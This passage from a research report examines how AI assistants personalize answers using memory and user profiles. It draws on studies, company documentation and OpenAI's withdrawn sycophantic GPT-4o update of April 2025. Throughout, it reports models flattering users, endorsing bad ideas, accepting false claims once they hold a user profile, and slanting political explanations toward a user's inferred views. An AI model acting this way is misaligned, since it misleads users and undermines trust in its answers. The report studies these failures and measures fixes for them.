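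In the newer study by Jain and colleagues, the 38 students also compared short explanations of US policies that models wrote with and without the students' chat history. They rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their own political views. Adding the history made no significant difference on average. But when a model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored about a quarter to half a point closer to the student's views than when it had inferred nothing. So an assistant that infers a user's politics may slant its explanations to match, even if the user never asks it to. The study didn't measure whether reading the explanations changed anyone's opinion.

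Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2026 that sycophantic AI reduces people's prosocial intentions and makes them more dependent on it. This is evidence that flattery can do harm whether or not the assistant has a profile of the user. Jain and colleagues also describe a ChatGPT user who became convinced, over a 300-hour conversation, that he had discovered a new mathematical formula. A single case can't show how common such episodes are, or whether what the system knew about him contributed.

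To test the echo-chamber claim directly, researchers could randomly switch memory on or off for a large group of real users. After several months, they could compare how extreme the two groups' views were and how well people could state the arguments against their own views. Two weeks of chats from 38 students are not enough to test the claim.

### Evidence that society becomes more divided

The claim that personalized language models could polarize society rests mostly on analogy. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, list polarization among the risks of these models, which nobody had yet released at scale. They cite evidence from social media, search engines and online extremist communities, and argue that if personalized news feeds show people less material from the other side, personalized chatbots may do the same.

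The analogy is reasonable but incomplete. A news feed chooses which subjects and posts someone sees, while a chatbot mostly answers questions the user has chosen. Many of those questions, like most of the students', are about coursework, code or cooking, where political slant hardly matters. But a chatbot also writes the explanation itself, in a private conversation, so other people can't see or challenge a slanted answer as they could a public post. The first difference suggests that chatbots would have a weaker effect than news feeds, and the second suggests a stronger one. Research on news feeds can't show which difference matters more.

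Kirk and colleagues also describe the opposite risk. If millions of people rely on the same system for information and writing, their language and tastes may become more alike. A society-wide study would have to test for both effects and separate them from the effects of news coverage, elections and social media.

### Adapting the tone but not the facts

One reply to these concerns is that personalization can change how an assistant speaks without changing what it presents as true. Jain and colleagues argue that a model can consider a person's self-image and still offer criticism, and can recognize someone's politics while introducing other views. GPT-5.1's results suggest that adding a profile does not necessarily make advice more flattering.

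However, training can link tone to agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained versions of a three-billion-parameter Llama model using an automated judge, which scored responses for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony according to instructions written by another model. The social harmony instructions rewarded responses that avoided "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training, models rewarded for these qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for models rewarded for the opposite qualities and 37.9% for a neutral version.

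That difference is small, and the researchers had picked 20 qualities that seemed likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen qualities, the effect went in both directions. A developer can probably avoid much of the problem by checking whether its instructions for a friendly tone also reward agreement. But the risk is not limited to badly written instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can reduce their accuracy and increase sycophancy.

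### Withholding the profile when it isn't relevant

Another reply is that the system can leave the profile out when a question doesn't need it. Several of the research groups tested this and similar fixes.

| Change to the system | Improvement | Cost or remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve only memories very similar to the question (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Leakage fell from 50% to 0%, sycophancy from 88% to 14% | Failure to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97% |
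| Have another model select the memories (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Leakage fell from 50% to 31% | Sycophancy barely changed, and failure to use helpful memories rose from 19% to 27% |
| Filter or condense the retrieved memories (Hu and colleagues) | Over-personalization scores improved by up to 20% | The methods with the largest gains lowered memory performance by up to 8.5% |
| Have the model consider whether the profile is needed (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5.4-mini's sycophancy score improved from 20 to 48 out of 100 | Its score without personalization was 99.5 |

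The strictest retrieval setting worked mainly because it switched memory off almost entirely. Having a model select the memories is more practical, but it hardly reduced sycophancy, probably because the memories that cause sycophancy are often relevant. For example, a user's belief that a diet cures diabetes is relevant to a question about diabetes, so a relevance filter lets it through. The assistant needs that memory to understand the question but shouldn't treat it as evidence.

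Wang and colleagues found the same pattern. Asking the model to consider whether it needed the user's profile raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details from 16 to 91. It helped much less with missing options. GPT-5.4-mini included 45% of the useful options, up from 39%, compared with 87% without personalization.

Pulipaka and colleagues got a better balance by having an algorithm examine examples of failures and rewrite the instructions for using memory. The resulting prompt instructed models to judge how relevant each memory was and never to treat a user's beliefs as facts. A simpler instruction to ignore memories unless strictly necessary suppressed much of the useful personalization too.

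### A shared model and competition between providers

An assistant without personalization is still not neutral. Kirk and colleagues point out that a shared model already reflects the preferences of the people who trained it, and that about 20 workers supplied 80% of the judgments in one early dataset. Zhang and colleagues found almost entirely secular responses, so a religious user may hear a narrower range of views from a shared model than from a personalized one.

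Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* that when providers compete, personalization can give every user good advice even if no provider shares any user's goals.

A simplified version of their example shows why. Two providers know which treatment works, and each of two patients wants the right one. Provider 1 gains 1 if the first patient chooses correctly, but 2 if the second patient does nothing. Provider 2 has the same interests with the patients reversed. If each provider must tell both patients the same thing, both providers stay silent and gain 2 each, because each would gain only 1 by speaking. If they can personalize, Provider 1 informs the first patient and Provider 2 informs the second, so both patients choose correctly and each provider gains 1.

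The general theorem relies on a condition about what providers and users want. Let Fⱼᵢ be what provider j gets out of user i's action. The condition is that

provider j's payoff = Σᵢ λⱼᵢFⱼᵢ + a constant

user i's payoff = Σⱼ wⱼᵢFⱼᵢ + a constant

where none of the weights λ and w are negative. In other words, each provider's interests in different users are separate, and each user's interests are a mixture of what the providers want from that user.

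Suppose a user is doing worse than they would with a perfectly aligned assistant. Any provider could offer that user such an assistant and win their business without changing anything for other users. In a stable market no provider gains from doing this, so the change can't increase any provider's Fⱼᵢ for that user. But the user's payoff is a weighted sum of those quantities, so it can't increase either, which contradicts the assumption. The guarantee is somewhat weaker when the condition holds only approximately. The perfectly aligned assistant in the comparison also has only the information that all the providers have.

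Collina and colleagues tested the condition on survey data, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. A weighted mixture of models matched a group's answers better than the best single model did, and adding models improved the fit. Among the political groups, very conservative people were the hardest to match. The test supports the idea that users' interests can be a mixture of providers' interests. It doesn't show that competition produces good advice, because the models weren't competing for users.

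The theorem also assumes that users can tell which assistant serves them best and will choose it, but they may instead choose the one that flatters them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared preferred and rejected responses in three collections of human choices. In Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable response 28% of the time and the less agreeable one 20% of the time. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the difference grew to 23 points. In Community Alignment, the difference was 1.5 points overall, and people slightly favored the less agreeable response for such claims. So a taste for flattery isn't universal, but competition could reward it where it exists. Providers can also have reasons to reduce flattery, as when OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025.

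The theorem does not cover social division, because each user's payoff depends only on that user's own action. If a million people each receive the slanted news they want, then in the model all of them are satisfied and nobody else is harmed. A provider with a long record of someone's preferences may also be hard to leave, which would weaken the competition that the argument depends on.

### Limits within which users may personalize

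Kirk and colleagues propose limits to address harms that users' own choices won't prevent. Their framework has three tiers, and nobody at a lower tier can override a rule made at a higher one.

| Tier | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed restrictions | National or international law, which the model's provider must implement | No terrorist content or threats of violence |
| Optional restrictions and requirements | The provider of the model or of the application | Several viewpoints on contentious questions |
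| Tailored requirements | The user | A preferred tone, length or style |

Under this framework, a company could require its assistant to correct factual errors regardless of the user's profile, and let the user decide how blunt the corrections are. The company could also require the assistant to present several viewpoints on whether cannabis should be legal, even to someone who has always supported legalization. Users would still have a good deal of freedom, since Kirk and colleagues accept that personalized models may express different political views within the limits of liberal democratic values.

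The framework assigns who makes each decision but doesn't settle what they should decide. Someone still has to determine which questions are contentious and which answers are factual errors, and people disagree about both. The framework also gives much power to the companies behind widely used models, because their restrictions bind every application built on those models. Kirk and colleagues call this both an opportunity and a threat.

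Models that correct a false claim when they have no profile of the user sometimes accept it when they have one, so a company also can't assume that its assistant will follow a rule about correcting false claims with every user. It can check by asking the same questions with and without a profile, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did, and comparing how often the assistant accepts false claims.

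## What deployed assistants do

Judging by the companies' own descriptions, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI all adapt to individual users in broadly the same way. The company stores text about each user, and the system gives the parts that seem relevant to the model, which all users share. This is the retrieved profile, one of the five methods. None of the companies says it keeps separate weights, a private adapter or a personal reward model for each user.

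### What the assistants remember

The table draws mainly on OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and a Meta help page, in versions from March to October 2026.

| Assistant | What the system draws on | On by default | What users can see and change | Training of shared models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
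| ChatGPT | Saved memories, past chats, custom instructions, files, connected apps | Not stated for personal accounts | An editable summary, and sources for some answers | Yes, if "Improve the model for everyone" is on |
| Claude | Memory files, and past chats on paid plans | Yes, except for sensitive topics and on business plans | Every memory file, to edit or delete | Not stated on the memory pages |
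| Gemini | Past chats, the user's instructions, connected apps | Past chats in the UK, but not the personalized use of connected apps | An editable summary | Yes, if "Keep activity" is on |
| Meta AI | Details from chats, profile data, activity on Meta's products | Not stated | A list of saved details, to delete | Yes |

Users who never open the settings get the defaults. Gemini uses past chats by default, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. It personalizes answers with Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data only if users opt in, as Google vice-president Josh Woodward explained in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (2026).

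The companies differ most on sensitive topics. Claude's memory leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in, and it never stores immigration status or criminal history. When Gemini's Memory is on, anything sensitive a user mentions in a chat may shape later answers. Google suggests using a temporary chat for anything the user wants to keep out of Memory.

Anthropic's rule has a drawback. *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude can take into account in later meal plans only if the user has turned sensitive topics on. The rule covers only memory, so on paid plans a user can still ask Claude to search old chats, including one about an election.

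Besides conversations, Meta AI uses a person's age and gender, and interests inferred from the posts and ads they look at. Meta's help page doesn't explain how the model receives this information. If it arrives as a label in the prompt, there is reason for caution, because Occhipinti and colleagues found that such labels moved models' judgments further from those of some groups.

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has also used conversations with Meta AI to help choose which ads and recommendations people see. Meta does this only in some regions, according to its help page. Fortune (2025) reported that the only way to opt out was not to use the assistant. Google says that it doesn't use Gemini chats to choose ads.

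Under Meta's policy, what someone asks Meta AI can now affect their feed. This weakens one argument for expecting chatbots to polarize people less than news feeds do, which is that users choose their own questions. Muse, the personal agent described in Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), also makes unprompted suggestions based on details a person may have mentioned only once.

### Deleting a memory

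Deleting a conversation has different effects in different products. In ChatGPT and Claude, a memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from, so the user has to delete both. To remove a fact from ChatGPT, the user may also have to remove files and disconnect apps that contain it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but doesn't delete the source.

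Deleting a Gemini chat stops Gemini from using it to personalize answers. But if a human reviewer has already seen the chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Meta AI may keep mentioning a deleted detail if it came up recently in conversation.

### Lists, summaries and searches

OpenAI and Anthropic have moved in opposite directions on how to store memories. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, kept a list of separate facts, written mostly when the user asked, and the facts went out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, from June 2026, describes the replacement, a background process that reads many conversations and keeps a synthesis of them up to date. For example, after a trip ends, the process changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Claude's earlier memory was a synthesis that the system rewrote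 every 24 hours. Its current memory is a set of short files, one per topic, which Claude updates during the chat.

A synthesis can resolve contradictions between old and new facts, while separate files make it easier for a user to find and correct a mistake. Neither company has published a comparison of the two designs. The better one may depend on the task, since the gap between written personas and retrieval also depended on the task.

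The amount of computing required seems to have been the main obstacle to offering the synthesis to everyone. OpenAI considered it practical to give free users a version that met its standards only after cutting the computing needed to serve them to about a fifth of what it had been. Storing even 100 million written profiles takes few resources by comparison.

Google's Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini to a user's other Google data, relies more on search. Gemini 3 can read a million tokens at once, but according to *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), one user's emails and photos often exceed this many times over. The system therefore searches them for each request and selects or condenses what it finds, a step Google calls context packing. A request for restaurants near the user's hotel may trigger searches for the booking, the flight and past restaurant reservations.

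Venkatachary also lists faults that Google has found. Gemini may plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes coffee, or suggest an anniversary dinner with a former partner. It may infer a taste for heavy metal from concert tickets the user bought for a brother. Most experiments use simulated users, each with a separate account, so they can't detect this last problem. A household account mixes several people's choices, and collecting more data from it doesn't separate them.

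Other companies are adding similar sources. Since October 2026, users on any ChatGPT plan have been able to connect their iCloud mail and calendar, according to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026).

### How personal data reach shared weights

A system without per-user weights can still train its shared model on personal data. Google trains Gemini on prompts and responses, and on the summaries, excerpts and inferences Gemini used to produce those responses, but not directly on Gmail inboxes or photo libraries. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* says the "summary" of a short email may be the email itself.

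Google takes steps to remove personal details before training. Woodward gives the example of a user asking Gemini for a license plate number. The aim is to teach the model that it can look up such a number, not what the number is. If this works, the shared weights will encode how to use a profile without encoding what any one profile contains. It would also give a large service an advantage that academic tests of retrieval miss, because those tests mostly use models that were not trained on millions of personalized conversations.

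Anthropic announced in August 2025 that Free, Pro and Max users could choose whether it trains on their chats. It doesn't explain on its memory pages whether that choice also covers memory files.

### Tone settings and the missing adapters

ChatGPT users can also choose a personality. Besides the default, OpenAI offers Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes finer controls, such as warmth, which users can set to More, Default or Less.

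These settings resemble conditioning tokens, because many users share each label and the service stores almost nothing per person. OpenAI hasn't explained whether it trained the model on the labels or whether each label adds instructions to the prompt. Picking one of seven personalities can convey up to 2.8 bits of information about a user, while a preference comparison conveys at most one bit. The choice also helps with cold start, because it works from the first day.

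As with Personalized Soups, the drawback is that users can adjust only what the developer thought of. All the personalities concern style, so a grieving user who wants a reply that affirms their faith has to write a custom instruction.

Some products use adapters, but for tasks or businesses rather than individuals. Apple has described small adapters for the language model on its phones, each for a task such as summarizing and shared by everyone who uses that feature. Google's cloud service lets a business train an adapter for a Gemini model on its own examples. Google's *Configure personalization and memory* describes a profile for each employee with their name, role and industry, plus a memory of recent conversations.

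Engineering evidence suggests why companies would use written profiles rather than a private adapter for each user. A profile works with every new version of a model, but an adapter fits only the weights it was trained for, so a company that replaces its model every few months would have to retrain millions of adapters each time. Users can also read and correct a profile. No company has given these as its reasons.

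### What users may not change

Choosing a ChatGPT personality doesn't change the model's abilities or safety rules. OpenAI sets out the wider limits in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then instructions from developers who build on the model, then those from users. Defaults that developers or users can change come last.

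Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar order. A few prohibitions, such as the one on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties, apply no matter what anyone asks. Businesses that build on Claude can change many defaults, and users can change some, for example by asking for harsh feedback or crude language. Both documents resemble the three tiers that Kirk and colleagues proposed, except that each company writes most of the top tier itself.

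Both companies default to balance on contested political questions. Claude's default is to give balanced information in neutral terms and not to volunteer opinions, although a business can adjust this, for example for a debate-practice app. Under the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, the model should take an objective point of view by default and should not change its position just to agree with a user who has stated a view. Of the three kinds of pluralism, the default is closest to Overton pluralism, and steering is available on request.

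A model can break these rules. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec already included a warning against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the company released its best-known sycophantic model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and published two explanations over the following days.

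OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked helpful on its own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

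Before the release, automated evaluations and trials with a small share of users gave good results, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among those it used to decide whether to release a model, and it went ahead.

The model that flattered users in April 2025 was shared and had learned from pooled feedback, so flattery can occur without personalization. Personal reward models could make it worse. If a user's clicks trained only that user's reward model, other people's judgments would not offset that user's preference for praise. The flattery would also be harder to notice. In April 2025, many people got the same model at once and compared examples in public, but a model that flattered only some users might have gone unreported.

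OpenAI wrote that one default could not suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. It promised users more control over the model's personality and broader public input into the defaults.

### Asking the public about defaults

In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of a study that asked about 1,000 people in several countries to judge how a model should respond to difficult prompts. OpenAI compared their judgments with its Model Spec. The participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't. In a 2023 experiment by Anthropic, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. Community Alignment, a dataset that researchers at Meta helped create, contains people's choices between responses instead of their views on rules.

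A public survey can help a company decide what everyone gets by default and which limits nobody can remove, while a user's profile personalizes answers within those limits. A survey also needs far fewer people than personalization does. With a random sample of 1,000, the margin of error on a yes-or-no question is about 3 percentage points, but it rises to about 22 points for a group that makes up 2% of the sample. Surveys therefore have the same problem with small and intersectional groups as annotation data.

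The company still picks the questions and decides what to do with the answers, so it can decline a change that most participants want. Participants also judge only a few prompts, and their agreement on those is weak evidence of how a model should answer the rest.

### Personal reward models as a jury

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a way to represent people in shared decisions continuously rather than through an occasional survey. The method first fits a factored reward model to participants' choices. A language model then writes several candidate responses. The reward models of a selected jury of participants each rank the candidates, and a voting rule picks one winner for everybody.

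Adding up the jurors' rewards would give more influence to people who choose consistently, because their weights are larger. Combining the jurors' rankings instead counts each juror equally, because a ranking depends only on the relative size of a person's weights.

To keep up with changing values, the developer periodically recruits new participants, fits their weights to the existing scoring functions, and drops the oldest jurors. Freedman proves a limit on how far such a jury can be from the current population:

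distance ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2

The distance is the Earth Mover's Distance between the jurors' preferences and the population's. Estimation error comes from fitting jurors' weights imperfectly, and sampling error from having a limited number of jurors. The jury includes the last ω rounds of recruits, and δ is the most the population's preferences can shift between rounds. If δ is 0.05 and the jury covers five rounds, outdated jurors add at most 0.1 to the distance. Using only the latest round removes this error but leaves a fifth as many jurors, which raises the sampling error.

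Freedman tested the idea with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose weights on six moral values she set by hand. Juries of 30 chose among responses to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Four voting rules usually picked the same winner in seven of the nine cases where all jurors came from one century, but in one of the three cases with jurors from different centuries.

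When the voting rules disagree, the choice of rule can decide which group's favourite wins. On gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant-runoff voting most often picked the favourite of the 16th-century jurors. Borda count and Copeland's method, which rewards winning head-to-head votes, most often picked the favourite of the 20th-century jurors. The 16th-century jurors agreed with one another much more than the others did, so they probably gained from rules that depend on first choices. Freedman prefers instant-runoff voting because language models tend to write near-duplicates, and under this rule similar responses don't split their supporters' votes.

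The experiment illustrates the procedure but is not evidence that the procedure would represent real people, since Freedman supplied both the values and the scoring functions. With the real annotators in Community Alignment, personal weights did not improve predictions. A jury built from such weights would either vote almost unanimously, and so act like a single shared reward model, or disagree because of noise. To represent real people, a jury would need scoring functions that capture their actual disagreements, such as those between people who want religious replies and people who want secular ones.

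A jury also gives everyone the same answer, whatever the minority prefers. That is acceptable for a decision people must share, such as a forum's moderation policy, but unnecessary for the tone of a private email. None of the four companies says it uses such a jury.

### What outsiders can't learn

The controls give users only a partial view of personalization. ChatGPT's memory summary can omit details that the system still uses, and the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. A user who suspects an answer is slanted can't see the full prompt that produced it.

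The published evaluations have gaps too. *Dreaming* reports that ChatGPT has become better at recalling context, following preferences and keeping facts current, but gives no results on whether the new memory increases sycophancy or brings up irrelevant details. Google names its system's faults but doesn't say how often they occur. Neither OpenAI nor Google has published how memory affects the accuracy of answers for different groups of users.

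The companies also don't disclose whether they use user IDs or demographic data when training reward models. Personal weights could exist in an internal experiment, or in a step that ranks candidate responses, without appearing on any help page. The lack of a public claim is therefore good evidence that the advertised features don't use personal weights, but weaker evidence that no internal system does.

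Outside researchers can compare answers with and without memory for a few volunteers, as Jain and colleagues did. A company could do this for a random sample of millions of users and publish the differences in accuracy, agreement and user satisfaction. It could also add a third condition, in which the assistant gets the same improved instructions for every user but no personal information, to measure how much of the benefit depends on personalization.
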